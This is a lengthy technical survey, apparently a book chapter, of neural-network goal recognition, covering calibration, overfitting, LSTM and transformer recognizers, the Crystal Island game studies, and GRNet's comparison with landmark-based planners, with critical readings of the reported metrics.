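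### What this does not guarantee

Ferrer and Ramos (2024), in *Evaluating Posterior Probabilities*, point out that the true distribution is available only in a simulation. Training data stand in for future data. Even with 100 identical walks, a result of 70 is compatible with a long-run frequency between about 61% and 79%.

Most sequences, however, occur once or never. With four directions to choose from, there are 268 million possible sequences of fourteen steps. The network therefore has to treat similar walks alike, and it needs data to learn which walks are similar, because the derivation doesn't specify this. In the Satellite domain, Chiari and colleagues found that GRNet's accuracy stayed below 40% with a fifth of its 55,000 training pairs and passed 60% with three fifths. Doubling the full set added little. In *Regularised Loss Function for Goal Recognition as a Deep Learning Task*,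 Olivato, Chiari and colleagues (2025) still call the need for large training sets the main disadvantage compared with planning, and they modify the loss to reduce that need.

A network can also fit its training records too closely, which is called overfitting. Maynard and colleagues' LSTM had 163,405 parameters, including the output layer, and they trained it on 100 paths per map. Suppose the 100 walks in the example differ slightly, for example because one person kept close to the wall and another paused. A large network can use these accidental differences to tell the walks apart, and give B a probability of 0.99 for the 70 that ended there and 0.01 for the other 30. Its training loss then drops to 0.01. But such differences don't help predict the goal of a new walk, so confident guesses there give a high loss on average, as the last row of the table shows.

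The usual precautions help to some extent. In *early stopping*, the programmer holds back part of the data, measures the loss on it after each epoch, and ends training when it stops improving. Min and colleagues held back 10% and stopped after seven epochs without improvement. *Dropout* switches off a random selection of units at each update, so that the network can't rely on a few units that have memorized particular records. Maynard and colleagues set the dropout rate to 0.1 or 0.2, and Min and colleagues set it to 0.75. Duhamel and colleagues had a more thorough solution, though few real buildings could supply enough data for it. A program generated new walks on their artificial maps throughout training, so the network might never see the same walk twice.

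Maynard and colleagues trained on truncated paths as well as full ones, because a network trained only on complete walks has no examples of people halfway down a corridor. This yields more sequences from the same walkers, but the length of a truncated path can reveal the goal. If everyone takes the shortest route, walks to A have 10 steps and walks to B have 14, so cutting them in half leaves 5 steps or 7. A network could then predict the exit from the number of steps alone and still score well on a test that cuts its paths in the same way. Cutting every walk after every step avoids this, because each length then includes all the walks that got that far.

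### Calibration

A recognizer is *calibrated* if its probabilities match how often the outcomes occur. For example, when it gives an exit 70%, people use that exit 70% of the time. Calibration alone is worth little because, as Ferrer and Ramos note, a system that always outputs the overall frequencies is perfectly calibrated but gives no information about the case at hand. If 60% of all visitors leave by B, such a recognizer could give B 60% for every visitor without observing any of them.

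*Rethinking Early Stopping* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025) splits the loss into calibration error and refinement error. Suppose a network gives B a probability of 0.95 for a large group of walks, and 70% of them end at B. The average loss is 0.935. Replacing 0.95 with 0.70 would reduce it to 0.611, so 0.324 of the loss is calibration error. The remaining 0.611 is refinement error, which no relabelling of the probabilities can remove. Berta and colleagues show that the two errors reach their minimums at different epochs, so early stopping on the total loss is a compromise that minimises neither.

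They advise stopping training when refinement is best and correcting the calibration afterwards. The standard correction, temperature scaling, raises every probability to the same power and rescales the results to add up to one. The programmer chooses the power that gives the lowest loss on held-back data. In the example, a power of 0.29 turns a probability of 0.95 into 0.70. The exit that ranked first stays first, as it does when β is lowered in the planner-based formula. Berta and colleagues add that large models trained in a single pass over their data are often well calibrated without correction, while training for many epochs, as in the goal recognizers described here, still tends to produce poor calibration.

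Anschel and Keren (2026), in *WoRD*, attribute overconfidence to cross-entropy itself, which they argue trains a network to place all its probability on the recorded goal even when the observations fit several. This is true of a single record. Over many records, however, walks that look the same but end at different goals push the probability below 1, which is why the ideal answer above is 0.70. Overconfidence therefore needs another cause, such as a network that can tell its training records apart or test data that differ from the training data.

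Anschel and Keren used real recordings of cars at roundabouts and pedestrians at intersections, and always tested at a location left out of training. One of the systems they tested was a classifier built on a GRU, a simpler relative of the LSTM that merges the input and forget gates. Cars on a roundabout share the same arc until they turn off, so a good recognizer should treat several exits as possible. In the worst tenth of time steps, the GRU gave the true exit an average probability of only 0.05, compared with 0.34 for Anschel and Keren's own method, which learns how agents move towards each goal and then applies Bayes' rule. The GRU also had the worse Brier score, the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the outcome, at 0.32 against 0.22.

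They report that the GRU gave at least 92% to a wrong exit in 48.4% of time steps for cars. That can't be a share of all time steps, because the GRU ranked the true exit first in 63.4% of them and so was wrong in at most 36.6%. The 48.4% may be a share of the confident predictions only. The other measures do support the complaint that the classifier was overconfident, but they come from places that were not in its training data, where the frequency argument gives no guarantee. If no recorded walk resembles O, there is no frequency to learn, and softmax still returns probabilities that add up to one. The argument also doesn't cover changes to the building after the records end.

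### One prediction at the end, or one after every step

GRNet reads the whole observation sequence and makes a single prediction. A guard following somebody through the building wants an updated prediction after every step. One way to get it is to rerun the network after each new action on all the actions seen so far. Serina, Chiari and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Efficient Online Goal Recognition through Deep Learning*, did this with GRNet and compared it with CLERNet, a new network that makes a prediction after every action.

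A network with an output at every step needs a label at every step. The obvious label is the true goal, copied to each step. By the derivation above, the ideal output after each step would then be the frequency of each goal given the steps so far, which is what the guard wants. Serina and colleagues object that copying "has not been proven to be effective", because a single action may contribute to one part of a goal and have little to do with another. CLERNet, like GRNet, scores individual facts instead of whole goals, so they label each action with the facts it helps bring about. In the plan for RED, lifting E off A makes it possible to stack E on D, so its label is "E is on D". A program finds these connections from the preconditions and effects of the actions, so the training labels depend on a domain model.

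The outputs then estimate what the latest action contributes. A separate routine adds them up over the steps and deletes facts that contradict newer predictions. The total is a score, and the frequency argument no longer applies to it.

Serina and colleagues use two measures. *Ranked first* is the share of steps at which the top-ranked goal is the true one. *Convergence* counts only the steps from which the recognizer stays right until the end. If it is right after actions 1, 4, 5 and 6 of a six-action plan, it scores 4/6 on the first measure and 3/6 on the second. Averaged over six planning domains, CLERNet scored 59.8% on ranked first and 56.0% on convergence, compared with 57.1% and 50.9% for GRNet. Both took about 6 milliseconds per prediction, so rereading the sequence added little time for GRNet. The larger gain in convergence suggests that CLERNet changes a correct answer less often.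 However, the comparison has no version of CLERNet trained on copied goal labels, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from the special labels and how much from predicting at every step.

### What recurrence adds

A network without recurrence needs an input of fixed size. The programmer picks a number of observations, say ten, and pads shorter sequences with zeros. Each of the ten positions has its own weights, so what the network learns about an action in the third position doesn't carry over to the seventh. Maynard and colleagues dealt with this by adding shifted copies of their training sequences. With room for four actions, the sequence AB became AB00, 0AB0 and 00AB. An LSTM doesn't need these copies because it applies the same weights at every step. Its number of parameters, 162,400, doesn't depend on the length of the walk.

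The main advantage of an LSTM is that it can retain information from much earlier in a sequence. Suppose people heading for A enter a building on the left and people heading for B enter on the right, and both groups then walk down the same corridor for ten steps. At the end of the corridor, only their first few steps distinguish them. An LSTM that has read the whole walk can still have that information in its cell state, but a model given only the last ten observations has no access to it.

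Both early studies shortened their inputs. Maynard and colleagues allowed at most ten positions and acknowledge that their LSTM could not benefit much from its strength on sequences. It did well on the maps, but so did an ordinary network without recurrence. On their planning problems, where most sequences had fewer than fifteen actions, an LSTM took longer to train and was not significantly better. Min and colleagues kept only the last ten actions to save training time, although players took 86 actions per goal on average. Their single-layer LSTM still beat a fixed-window network, with an accuracy of 66.4% against 62.4%. A longer memory can't explain the difference, since the LSTM received no more than ten actions, but sharing weights across steps or the embeddings might. These experiments therefore provide little evidence about how well an LSTM recognizes goals from long histories.

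### Attention and transformers

With a plain LSTM, all the information the output layer receives about the sequence has to fit into the final output vector. GRNet has an attention layer, which gives the LSTM's output at each step a weight, with the weights adding up to one, and passes on the weighted average. If the agent stacks R on E early in the observed sequence and then does several uninformative things, the attention layer can give most of the weight to the output from that early step, so the LSTM doesn't have to preserve the information through all the later steps.

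Transformers, introduced in 2017, replace recurrence with attention. Each layer compares every observation with every other, so the first action can directly affect how the network interprets the last, however many lie between them. During training, a transformer can process all positions at once, whereas an LSTM must process them in order. The number of comparisons grows with the square of the sequence length, from 196 for fourteen observations to a million for a thousand. The network also needs extra information about the order of the observations, because the comparisons alone ignore it. Chiari's doctoral thesis, *Deep Learning Approaches to Goal Recognition*, studies a recognizer based on the transformer BERT alongside GRNet.

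Recurrent networks are still used for goal recognition. An LSTM can process a new observation using only its previous hidden and cell states, which suits a recognizer that has to keep up with a moving agent. CLERNet (2025) is an LSTM. *GRAML* (Shamir and Mirsky, 2025) also uses a recurrent network, but instead of applying a softmax over a fixed list of goals, it is trained to place sequences close together if they lead to the same goal and far apart if they don't.

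## Recognizing the goals of people playing a game

A video game can log everything its players do, so training examples are easy to collect. From 2014 to 2017, Min and colleagues used such logs in the first sustained attempt to recognize people's goals with trained networks. Their game, Crystal Island, teaches microbiology. Players visit a research camp on a remote island where people are falling ill, and have to identify the disease and its source. They walk around the camp, talk to its staff, read books and posters, test food in a laboratory and finally submit a diagnosis to the nurse.

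The data come from 137 eighth-grade pupils, who performed 77,182 actions and achieved 893 goals, or one goal every 86.4 actions. Seven events count as goals:

| Goal | Share of all actions that led up to it |
|---|---|
| Run a lab test on the contaminated food | 26.6% |
| Submit a diagnosis | 17.1% |
| Speak with the cook | 15.2% |
| Speak with the bacteria expert | 12.5% |
| Speak with the virus expert | 11.2% |
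| Speak with a sick patient | 11.0% |
| Speak with the nurse | 6.4% |

The majority baseline, which always predicts "lab test", is right 26.6% of the time. Each goal counts only the first time a player achieves it, so the 137 players could achieve at most 959 goals, and they achieved 93% of these. Because players achieved nearly all the goals, the recognizer's task is mostly to predict which one comes next.

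### Why a planner suits these players badly

A planner-based recognizer relies on the agent being at least roughly efficient, but the pupils had never played the game, and it doesn't tell them what the seven goals are. According to Min and colleagues, players may explore without pursuing a particular goal, achieve one by accident, or suddenly abandon one. If a pupil wanders through the camp, looks into the dining hall and ends up talking to the cook, a comparison of plan costs treats the wandering as evidence that talking to the cook was not the goal.

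The domain model is another obstacle. Kim, Goslen and colleagues (2023), in *Language Model-Based Player Goal Recognition in Open-World Digital Games*, argue that an open-world game has too many states and actions to write down. A player may also want something that isn't a state of the game world, such as the answer to a question about the story. *Knowledge Goal Recognition for Interactive Narratives* adapts a classical recognizer to such goals and reports that the recognizer often rejected a simulated player's true goals.

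These are good reasons to expect a planner to do badly on Crystal Island. But Min and colleagues compared their networks only with other trained recognizers, so their experiments don't show how much worse a planner would have done.

### Labelling actions by the next goal achieved

Training requires a true goal for every sequence, but nobody asked the pupils what they were trying to do, so Min, Ha and colleagues (2014), in *Deep Learning-Based Goal Recognition in Open-Ended Digital Games*, labelled the logs afterwards. They labelled every action between one goal and the next with the later goal. They then deleted the actions that achieve goals, which would give away the answer, and everything a player did after the last goal.

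Suppose a pupil has just spoken with the nurse and decides to test some food. On the way to the laboratory she passes the dining hall, goes in and talks to the cook. All her actions since speaking with the nurse are now labeled "speak with the cook", including those she took in order to test the food. The label records the outcome, which may not be what she intended. If she had given up on the lab test, the labels would not show that she had ever planned it.

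By the frequency argument in the previous section, a network trained on these labels should learn how often players who have acted in a certain way achieve each goal next. This forecast matches a player's intention only if the goal players achieve next is usually the one they are pursuing. It may be enough for a game to prepare the next scene, but it is less useful for noticing that a pupil is trying to do something and failing.

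Deleting the actions after the last goal also makes the test somewhat easier than real use. During play, a program can't identify which actions come after a player's last goal, so it would have to make predictions for those too.

### From hand-written formulas to an LSTM

Before the networks, the strongest recognizer for this game was a *Markov logic network*, which combines logical formulas with probabilities. Experts write the formulas, and a program learns a weight for each one from data. A situation that violates a formula becomes less probable, but not impossible. For a candidate goal g, let nᵢ(g) be the number of times formula i holds if g is the true goal, and let wᵢ be its weight. Then

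P(g | O) is proportional to exp(Σ wᵢ nᵢ(g))

For example, one formula might be that a player in the laboratory will run the lab test next. If its weight is 1.5 and no other formula applies, the probability that the player's next goal is the lab test is exp(1.5) / (exp(1.5) + 6), or 43%, and the probability of each of the other six goals is 9.5%.

With one set of formulas, this method reached an accuracy of 48.4%. Experts later wrote a set based on signs of progress specific to this game, which raised accuracy to 55.21%. In 2014, Min and colleagues reached 62.3% without any formulas, using a feedforward network that took the last five actions as input. They first trained the network to reconstruct its inputs after randomly setting half of them to zero, then trained it to predict the goals. Min, Mott and colleagues replaced this network with an LSTM in *Player Goal Recognition in Open-World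 Digital Games with Long Short-Term Memory Networks*.

For each action, the LSTM receives the action's type (one of 19), its location (one of 39), the state of the story, and the goals achieved so far. The story state records which of four milestones the player has passed, such as submitting a correct diagnosis. The earlier goals fill seven slots in the order the player achieved them. Embedding these ten items gives the LSTM 200 numbers per action. In the 2014 experiments, adding details such as whom the player talked to or which food the player tested did not improve accuracy, which was 61.7% with them and 62.3% without.

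A network with one LSTM layer reached 66.35% accuracy. In 2017, Min and colleagues added a second layer, which takes the first layer's output at every step as its input, and reached 67.68%. A third layer lowered accuracy to 66.26%. They tested on pupils who were not in the training data, but they chose each network's settings by the same scores they report, which inflates the results a little. This inflation is too small to explain the gain from replacing formulas with networks, but it may explain the 1.3 points gained from the second layer, for which they give no significance test.

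It is less clear what the networks learned. In 2014, average accuracy rose from 48.7% with one action to 60.4% with five. Each additional action came with an additional earlier goal, so the experiment can't separate the effect of more actions from the effect of more earlier goals.

In *Enhancing Multimodal Goal Recognition in Open-World Games with Natural Language Player Reflections*, Gupta, Carpenter and colleagues tested these inputs separately on a later version of the game with ten goals. An LSTM was right 37.4% of the time given only the player's recent actions, 38.7% given only the player's locations, and 50.7% given only the goals already achieved. Much of the accuracy may therefore come from knowing the order in which pupils tend to work through the story. In the original data, knowing the earlier goals is sometimes enough by itself, because once a player has achieved six of the seven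 goals, any later action in the data must lead to the seventh.

### A second game

*A Generalized Multidimensional Evaluation Framework for Player Goal Recognition* (Min, Baikadi and colleagues, 2016) repeats the comparison on Crystal Island: Uncharted Discovery, a game for younger children. The game has 12 goals, divided among four quests about landforms and navigation. The data cover 828 fifth-grade pupils from eight schools, who performed 811,647 actions and achieved 7,652 goals.

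The LSTM was again the most accurate, but it reached only 35.32%, compared with 32.26% for the feedforward network, 24.40% for the Markov logic network and 13.5% for the majority baseline. Accuracy was low even though this data set is more than ten times as large as the first. The problem is harder because there are more candidate goals, and because players can have several quests open at once and pursue the goals within a quest in any order. If a child works on two goals in turn, the labelling rule assigns all the actions to whichever goal comes first.

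### Measuring how early a recognizer is right

An average over all actions includes the last few before a goal, when the player may already be standing in front of the cook. Predictions at that point are the easiest to get right and the least useful. To offer a hint or adjust the story, the game needs a correct prediction while the player is still on the way. A wrong prediction near the end can still do harm, as Min and colleagues note, because a mistaken change to the game could confuse a player who is about to succeed.

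The usual measure of earliness is the *convergence point*. A sequence *converges* if the recognizer's last prediction is correct. If the sequence has n actions and the recognizer is right from action k onwards, the sequence's score is k/n. The convergence point is the average score over all converged sequences, and lower is better.

Min and colleagues use a small example to show a flaw in this measure. Two recognizers each predict the goal after every action in two sequences of three actions. Both are right throughout the first sequence, so both score 1/3 on it. In the second sequence, recognizer 1 is wrong all three times, while recognizer 2 is wrong once and then right twice, for a score of 2/3. The measure excludes the sequence that recognizer 1 got wrong, so recognizer 1's convergence point is 0.33. Recognizer 2's is the average of 1/3 and 2/3, or 0.5. The worse recognizer therefore gets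 the better, lower score. A recognizer that always answered "lab test" would score even better on long sequences, since whenever it is right, it is right from the first action.

The *standardized convergence point* includes every sequence and gives those that don't converge a score of (n + p)/n, where p is a penalty. With p = 1, recognizer 1 scores 4/3 on the second sequence, and its average rises to 0.83. Recognizer 2 stays at 0.5, which is now the better average.

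The penalty for never finding the goal matters less in long sequences. Over 86 actions, a recognizer that never finds the goal scores 87/86, or 1.01, barely different from the 1.00 it would score for finding the goal only at the last action.

For this reason, it also helps to look at the *n-early convergence rate*, the share of sequences in which the last n + 1 predictions are all correct. With n = 0, only the last prediction has to be correct, and with n = 1, the last two do. The table gives the results for the first game, in percent.

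| Recognizer | Accuracy | Convergence point | Standardized convergence point | Last prediction right | Last two right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Markov logic network | 55.21 | 30.80 | 67.66 | 49.09 | 46.71 |
| Feedforward network | 62.43 | 41.30 | 62.66 | 70.06 | 64.93 |
| One-layer LSTM | 66.35 | 33.34 | 53.19 | 71.32 | 68.81 |
| Two-layer LSTM | 67.68 | not reported | 48.69 | 72.91 | 71.90 |

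The Markov logic network has the best convergence point, but only because the measure covers just the half of the sequences that it got right in the end. It ranks last on the standardized version. The two LSTMs lead the feedforward network more clearly in earliness than in the share of correct last predictions. In the second game, however, the lead in earliness disappears, with a standardized convergence point of 75.63% for the LSTM and 75.73% for the feedforward network.

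Min and colleagues found that the accuracy of both LSTMs first peaked about 20% of the way to a goal, fell until about 40%, and then rose to its highest level at the end. They suspect that the first actions are informative because players often choose a goal near the previous one, and that the dip comes when players cross the large outdoor area between buildings. A path across open ground could lead to many destinations, like the shared corridor in the earlier example.

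### Adding what players look at

Later researchers looked for better evidence of players' goals. Min, Mott and colleagues (2017), in *Multimodal Goal Recognition in Open-World Digital Games*, attached eye trackers to pupils' laptops. Whenever a player's eyes rested on an object for more than a quarter of a second, the game logged a "look" action with the object's name. The study had 140 players, 118 of them with gaze data, and 12 goals, including one for off-task behaviour. Always predicting the most common goal would have been correct 19.1% of the time.

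On 40 players held back for testing, the LSTM's accuracy was 37.15% without gaze data and 39.65% with it. The evidence that gaze data helps is weaker than this suggests, because when Min and colleagues compared four versions of the LSTM on the other 100 players to choose the settings, gaze data improved one version by 0.9 points and made the other three worse by 1.0 to 4.1 points. Accuracy may have fallen because the LSTM received a fixed number of recent actions, so each "look" pushed out an older game event.

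The LSTMs in the same comparison received up to 50 or 100 actions instead of ten, and longer histories brought no clear benefit here either. Without gaze data, doubling the limit from 50 to 100 raised accuracy by 0.6 points with one encoding of the actions and lowered it by 2.3 points with the other.

### Asking players for their plans

A more direct way to learn what players intend is to ask them. In *Robust Player Plan Recognition in Digital Games with Multi-Task Multi-Label Learning*, Goslen, Carpenter and colleagues (2022) used a version of Crystal Island with a planning tool, in which 144 pupils chose goals from a menu and attached the actions they meant to take. The labels are the goals that players declared, rather than the goals they achieved next. An LSTM predicted which of five categories the declared goals belonged to and which of four clusters the planned actions fell into. A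 player could have several goals at once.

The LSTM's predictions were scored with the F-measure, which is high only if most of the predicted labels are correct and the network predicts most of the true ones. The scores are averaged over the categories with equal weight, so a rare goal counts as much as a common one. The LSTM scored 0.42 for goals and 0.40 for planned actions. Training one network on both tasks raised the score for planned actions to 0.42 but did not improve the score for goals.

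Players often left old plans in the tool after carrying them out. When Goslen and colleagues removed completed goals and plans from the labels, the scores rose to 0.45 and 0.43. Removing them changed the correct answers in both training and testing, so it is hard to tell how much the network itself improved.

Declared goals are closer to pupils' intentions than the next event in the log is, but the two can still differ. Some pupils rarely opened the tool, and others changed their minds without updating it. Kim and colleagues add that players may not clearly know their own goals in advance. Goslen, Taub and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Student Planning in Game-Based Learning Environments for Self-Regulated Learning Analytics*, likewise observe that students often struggle to set goals and make efficient plans. At some moments, then, a player may have no definite goal to recognize.

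### Reading the log as text

In 2023, Kim and colleagues used data from the same 144 pupils to train T5, a small language model with 60 million parameters. It received the game log as text, so it could draw on what it had already learned about words such as "read" and "laboratory". T5 scored 51.5 on the averaged F-measure (here out of 100), compared with 45.2 for an LSTM.

They then gave T5 evidence *against* each goal. For each goal, a program listed the events that never occurred in the training data while players had that goal. If any of these events appeared in a new sequence, the program added them to the text as evidence against the goal. This raised the score to 52.5. Making separate lists for different stages of play, so that an event could count against a goal early on but not later, raised it to 56.5.

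Nearly all of this improvement comes from one category. Between plain T5 and the final version, the score for "form diagnosis" rose from 49.1 to 74.3, while the other four categories together fell slightly. "Form diagnosis" accounts for only 6% of the labels, so the overall improvement comes from a modest number of sequences. Plain T5's advantage over the LSTM is spread across more categories. It scored higher in four of the five, though lower on the most common one, "gather information".

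### Using what players write

Some versions of Crystal Island occasionally pause and prompt players to write what they have learned and what they plan to do next. Gupta and colleagues collected 729 of these reflections from 156 pupils. One network predicted goals from the reflections, another from the game log, and a third combined their predictions. Always predicting the most common of the ten goals would have been right 15% of the time.

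The best network without reflections was right 54.24% of the time and the best one with them 57.89%, but the two used different information from the log. The first used locations and earlier goals, and adding reflections to the same information raised its accuracy only to 54.87%. One pupil wrote that they were almost certain the disease was influenza, then submitted a diagnosis. Another wrote only that the sickness was spreading from person to person, which reveals little about the conversations with the cook and the lead scientist that followed.

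In many of the recognizer's errors, the correct goal was its second or third guess. The player's next goal was among its top three guesses 89% of the time. This may be partly because some players had several goals in mind, but three guesses among ten goals also make the task much easier.

In *Enhancing stealth assessment in game-based learning through goal recognition*, Gupta, Min and colleagues (2025) found an even smaller benefit from reflections. On data from 119 pupils, adding reflections to the game log raised accuracy from 57.29% to 57.89% but lowered the share of sequences with a correct last prediction from 62.84% to 61.55%.

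Gupta and colleagues mainly asked whether recognized goals help predict what pupils learn. They fed the recognizer's output into a second network that predicted whether each pupil would score above the median on four topics in a test after the game. Accuracy improved on all four, for example from 60.1% to 65.1% on viruses and from 71.1% to 75.6% on bacteria. Predictions of the overall test score did not improve. A forecast of the next event can be useful even if it reveals little about intention, because a pupil who is about to visit the virus expert will probably hear about viruses whatever their intention. All the tests used stored logs, so they don't show whether a game that acted on such predictions during a lesson would help pupils learn.

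## Predicting goals that are not on a fixed list

The networks for Crystal Island can only predict goals they were built with, because softmax divides all the probability among those goals. Suppose a third exit, C, is added to the building with exits A and B. A network trained on the old records has no output for C. A programmer can add one, but its weights start out random and the records contain no walks to C, so the network needs new records and more training. A planner-based recognizer takes the list of candidate goals as an input, so its user only has to add C to the list and the map.

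A fixed list of goals is impractical for Blocksworld. With 22 lettered blocks, an agent can build 9,240 different towers of three blocks and 175,560 of four. A softmax network would need an output and training examples for each tower.

A network can predict goals that are not on a fixed list by describing each goal piece by piece. The pieces can be parts of a picture or facts about the world, and the choice between them matters a great deal.

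### Drawing the goal from 36 bits

*LSTM-Based Goal Recognition in Latent Space* (Amado, Aires and colleagues, 2018) uses pictures of puzzles and an *autoencoder*, a network that learns to compress its input and then rebuild it. The first half, the encoder, turns a picture into 36 bits, and the second half, the decoder, turns 36 bits back into a picture.

Each state of the puzzle also gets a number, so a sequence of observed pictures becomes something like 22, 23, 33, 48, 12. An LSTM with 512 units reads these numbers through an embedding. It has 36 outputs, one for each bit of the goal's code. The sigmoid function σ keeps each output o between 0 and 1, independently of the others. The training loss is the cross-entropy of each bit, which is −ln o if the bit should be 1 and −ln(1 − o) if it should be 0. The decoder draws the goal from the predicted code. Nobody has to supply candidate goals,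 and 36 bits allow for about 69 billion codes.

Amado and colleagues tested this on three sliding-tile puzzles, two versions of the game Lights Out (in which switching one light also switches its neighbours) and the Tower of Hanoi. The training sets were small, with 224 to 2,520 sequences. In the first test, every true goal had appeared in training, but the test sequences had not. Given half of each sequence, the LSTM identified the goal in every problem in all six domains. With a tenth, its accuracy ranged from 17% to 83%.

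These percentages come from six problems per domain, so a single problem changes the accuracy by about 17 percentage points. A recognizer with a true accuracy of only 61% would get all six right about one time in twenty. On the Tower of Hanoi, accuracy fell from 100% to 67% when the observed share rose from 50% to 70%, a difference of only two problems.

The symbolic recognizers in the same test had to use a domain model that a program had derived from the pictures, and they performed poorly with it. On the harder version of Lights Out, with 50% of the observations available, Ramírez and Geffner's 2009 method always included the true goal in its answer, but it returned 5.6 of the 6 candidates on average and took two minutes per problem. The LSTM returned one goal in a third of a second.

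The second test used 30 sequences from each of five domains, with goals that had never appeared in training. The LSTM identified the correct goal in none of the 150. Amado and colleagues report a "reconstruction accuracy", an estimate of how close the LSTM came to the correct goal, of between 48.6% and 58.4%.

If that figure is the share of correct bits, tossing a coin for each bit would score 50%, or 18 of the 36, compared with 21 in the best domain. A code is only useful if nearly all of it is right. If each bit were right 90% of the time, independently of the others, the whole code would be right only 0.9³⁶ of the time, or 2.3%. Getting half of the codes completely right would take 98.1% accuracy per bit. Coin tossing may also be too low a baseline. If some bits have the same value in most states, a program could do better than chance by always giving each bit its usual value, without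 looking at the agent.

Amado and colleagues conclude that a goal has to be in the training set for the network to predict it. Two features of their design probably contributed to this limitation. The numbers that stand for states are arbitrary, so the input doesn't show that states 22 and 23 have most of their tiles in the same place. The autoencoder also learned its bits to rebuild pictures, so a single bit doesn't have to represent a fact such as "tile 3 is in the corner". An LSTM trained this way can get a low loss by memorizing the complete code of each training goal, without learning parts that it could combine into the code of a new goal.

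### One output for every fact

In planning, a goal is a set of facts, each with a meaning of its own. GRNet, the network by Chiari and colleagues, has one output for each possible fact, such as "E is on D", which makes 506 outputs in Blocksworld.

For Blocksworld, GRNet uses embeddings of 119 numbers and an LSTM with 354 units, followed by the attention layer described earlier. The output layer gives each of the 506 facts a score between 0 and 1. In training, the label for a sequence that led to RED is 1 for the facts that make up RED and 0 for the others. The loss is the same bit-by-bit cross-entropy as before. By the frequency argument, the ideal score for a fact is the share of identical sequences whose goal included it.

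The fact "E is on D" is part of RED, BED and every other tower with E on top of D. The network therefore learns something about all of these towers from sequences that led to any one of them, and it can give high scores to a combination of facts that never occurred together in training.

To answer a particular problem, GRNet needs the candidate goals after all. It adds up the scores of the facts in each candidate and picks the highest total:

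score(G) = Σ o(f), where the sum runs over the facts f in G

Chiari and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that picks up block C, stacks it on B and picks up F. One candidate goal is "F on C, C on B" and the other is "G on H, H on F". Suppose the network's scores are as follows:

| Candidate | First fact | Second fact | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| F on C, C on B | 0.017 | 1.000 | 1.017 |
| G on H, H on F | 0.000 | 0.003 | 0.003 |

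The first candidate has by far the highest total, but nearly all of it comes from "C on B", which the agent has already achieved. The network gives only 0.017 to "F on C", even though the agent is holding F. If the second candidate had been "A on C, C on B", the two totals could have differed by as little as 0.017. The candidate list makes the task much easier, because the network only has to rank a few goals and can still pick the right one with half of the facts wrong. Amado and colleagues' LSTM worked without such a list.

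### What goes wrong when scores are added

Adding up scores favours goals with more facts. Suppose goal X consists of two facts that the network scores at 0.9 each, and goal Y consists of four other facts that it scores at 0.5 each. X gets 1.8 and Y gets 2.0, so GRNet chooses Y.

If we read the scores as probabilities, Y is the wrong choice. Suppose X and Y are the only candidates and the facts are independent. Each fact in X has odds of 0.9 to 0.1, or 9, and each fact in Y has odds of 0.5 to 0.5, or 1. Multiplying the odds makes X 81 times as probable as Y, which gives X a probability of 98.8%. The sum favours Y because every fact in a goal adds to its score, even a fact with a probability of only 0.5. For the same reason, a goal that contains all the facts of another goal can never score lower than it.

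Averaging would fix the first example, since X would get 0.9 and Y 0.5, but it has the opposite bias, toward smaller goals. If "E on D" scores 1.0 and "R on E" scores 0.8, a goal that consists only of "E on D" would beat the goal that includes both. If the scores were multiplied, a single score near zero would eliminate the true goal, whereas in a sum it lowers the total by at most one point. Multiplying also treats the facts as independent, which they aren't, since D and R can't both be directly on E. Chiari and colleagues present the sum as a simple choice and don't compare it with alternatives. Either bias matters only when the candidates in a problem differ in size. Across the test problems, goals range from 4 to 16 facts in Blocksworld but only from 2 to 4 in Logistics, a domain about delivering packages.

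The totals also aren't a probability distribution over goals. In the worked example, their sum is close to one (1.02) only by coincidence, and with longer goals it could be 20. Chiari applies softmax to the totals when combining GRNet with a landmark recognizer, which turns 1.017 and 0.003 into 0.734 and 0.266. The results add up to one, but they depend on how many facts a goal has. For example, the network might give a score of 1 to every fact in the true goal and 0 to every other fact, with nine other candidate goals that share no facts with the true one. If the true goal has two facts, softmax gives it e²/(e² + 9), or 45%. If it has eight, softmax gives it 99.7%. A security guard who acts only above 90% would act in the second case but not the first, although the network's scores for individual facts are equally confident in both.

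The gap between the two best totals can still be a useful warning sign. *Fast and Slow Goal Recognition* (Chiari, Gerevini and colleagues, 2024) uses it to help decide when to run a planner.

### GRNet and the landmark recognizer

Chiari and colleagues made 55,000 training pairs for each of six domains. They generated random planning problems, had a planner solve each one in up to four ways, and kept between 30% and 70% of the actions in each plan. For the published test, they used plans from a different planner. They compared their results with those of Pereira and colleagues' landmark recognizer, using the score that gives more weight to landmarks shared by few candidate goals.

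Chiari and colleagues first released their results in October 2022. With 30% of the actions observed, GRNet had an accuracy of 77.0% in Zenotravel, a domain about flying passengers between cities, compared with 47.9% for the landmark recognizer. In Satellite the figures were much closer, at 71.9% and 69.0%. The version published in 2023 no longer gives the landmark recognizer full credit for ties. A recognizer that returns k tied goals gets 1/k if one of them is right. This version uses 1,000 test problems per domain:

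| Domain | Landmarks, 30% | GRNet, 30% | Landmarks, 50% | GRNet, 50% | Landmarks, 70% | GRNet, 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 38.9 | 52.4 | 53.0 | 71.1 | 72.3 | 84.9 |
| Depots | 47.5 | 59.8 | 65.9 | 74.7 | 78.8 | 84.9 |
| Driverlog | 41.3 | 65.4 | 59.1 | 78.4 | 76.3 | 86.2 |
| Logistics | 55.5 | 68.8 | 73.9 | 80.4 | 85.1 | 89.2 |
| Satellite | 74.0 | 75.1 | 84.4 | 88.3 | 92.3 | 96.1 |
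| Zenotravel | 49.7 | 76.9 | 69.9 | 89.2 | 88.2 | 96.8 |

GRNet leads the landmark recognizer everywhere in this table, by an average of 15 points when 30% of the plan is observed and 8 points at 70%. With the complete plan, the average lead is under 2 points, and the landmark recognizer is slightly ahead in Depots. GRNet's advantage is therefore largest when little of the plan is observed, even though, unlike the landmark recognizer, it doesn't receive the start state. Its lead of about one point in Satellite at 30% is too small to mean much on 1,000 problems.

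The lead also depends on the test set. Chiari and colleagues extended the one Pereira and colleagues had used, which has only 84 problems in four of the six domains. In that original set, all the plans for a given set of candidate goals begin from the same start state, so Chiari and colleagues added other start states for variety. On the original problems alone, GRNet's average lead at 30% observed is 8 points instead of 15, and its lead in Zenotravel shrinks from 27 points to 7. In Satellite at 70%, the landmark recognizer scores 93.5% to GRNet's 84.5%, which Chiari and colleagues attribute to candidate goals too similar for GRNet to tell apart. With 84 problems, each of these figures could easily be off by several points, but I still trust the direction of GRNet's advantage more than its size.

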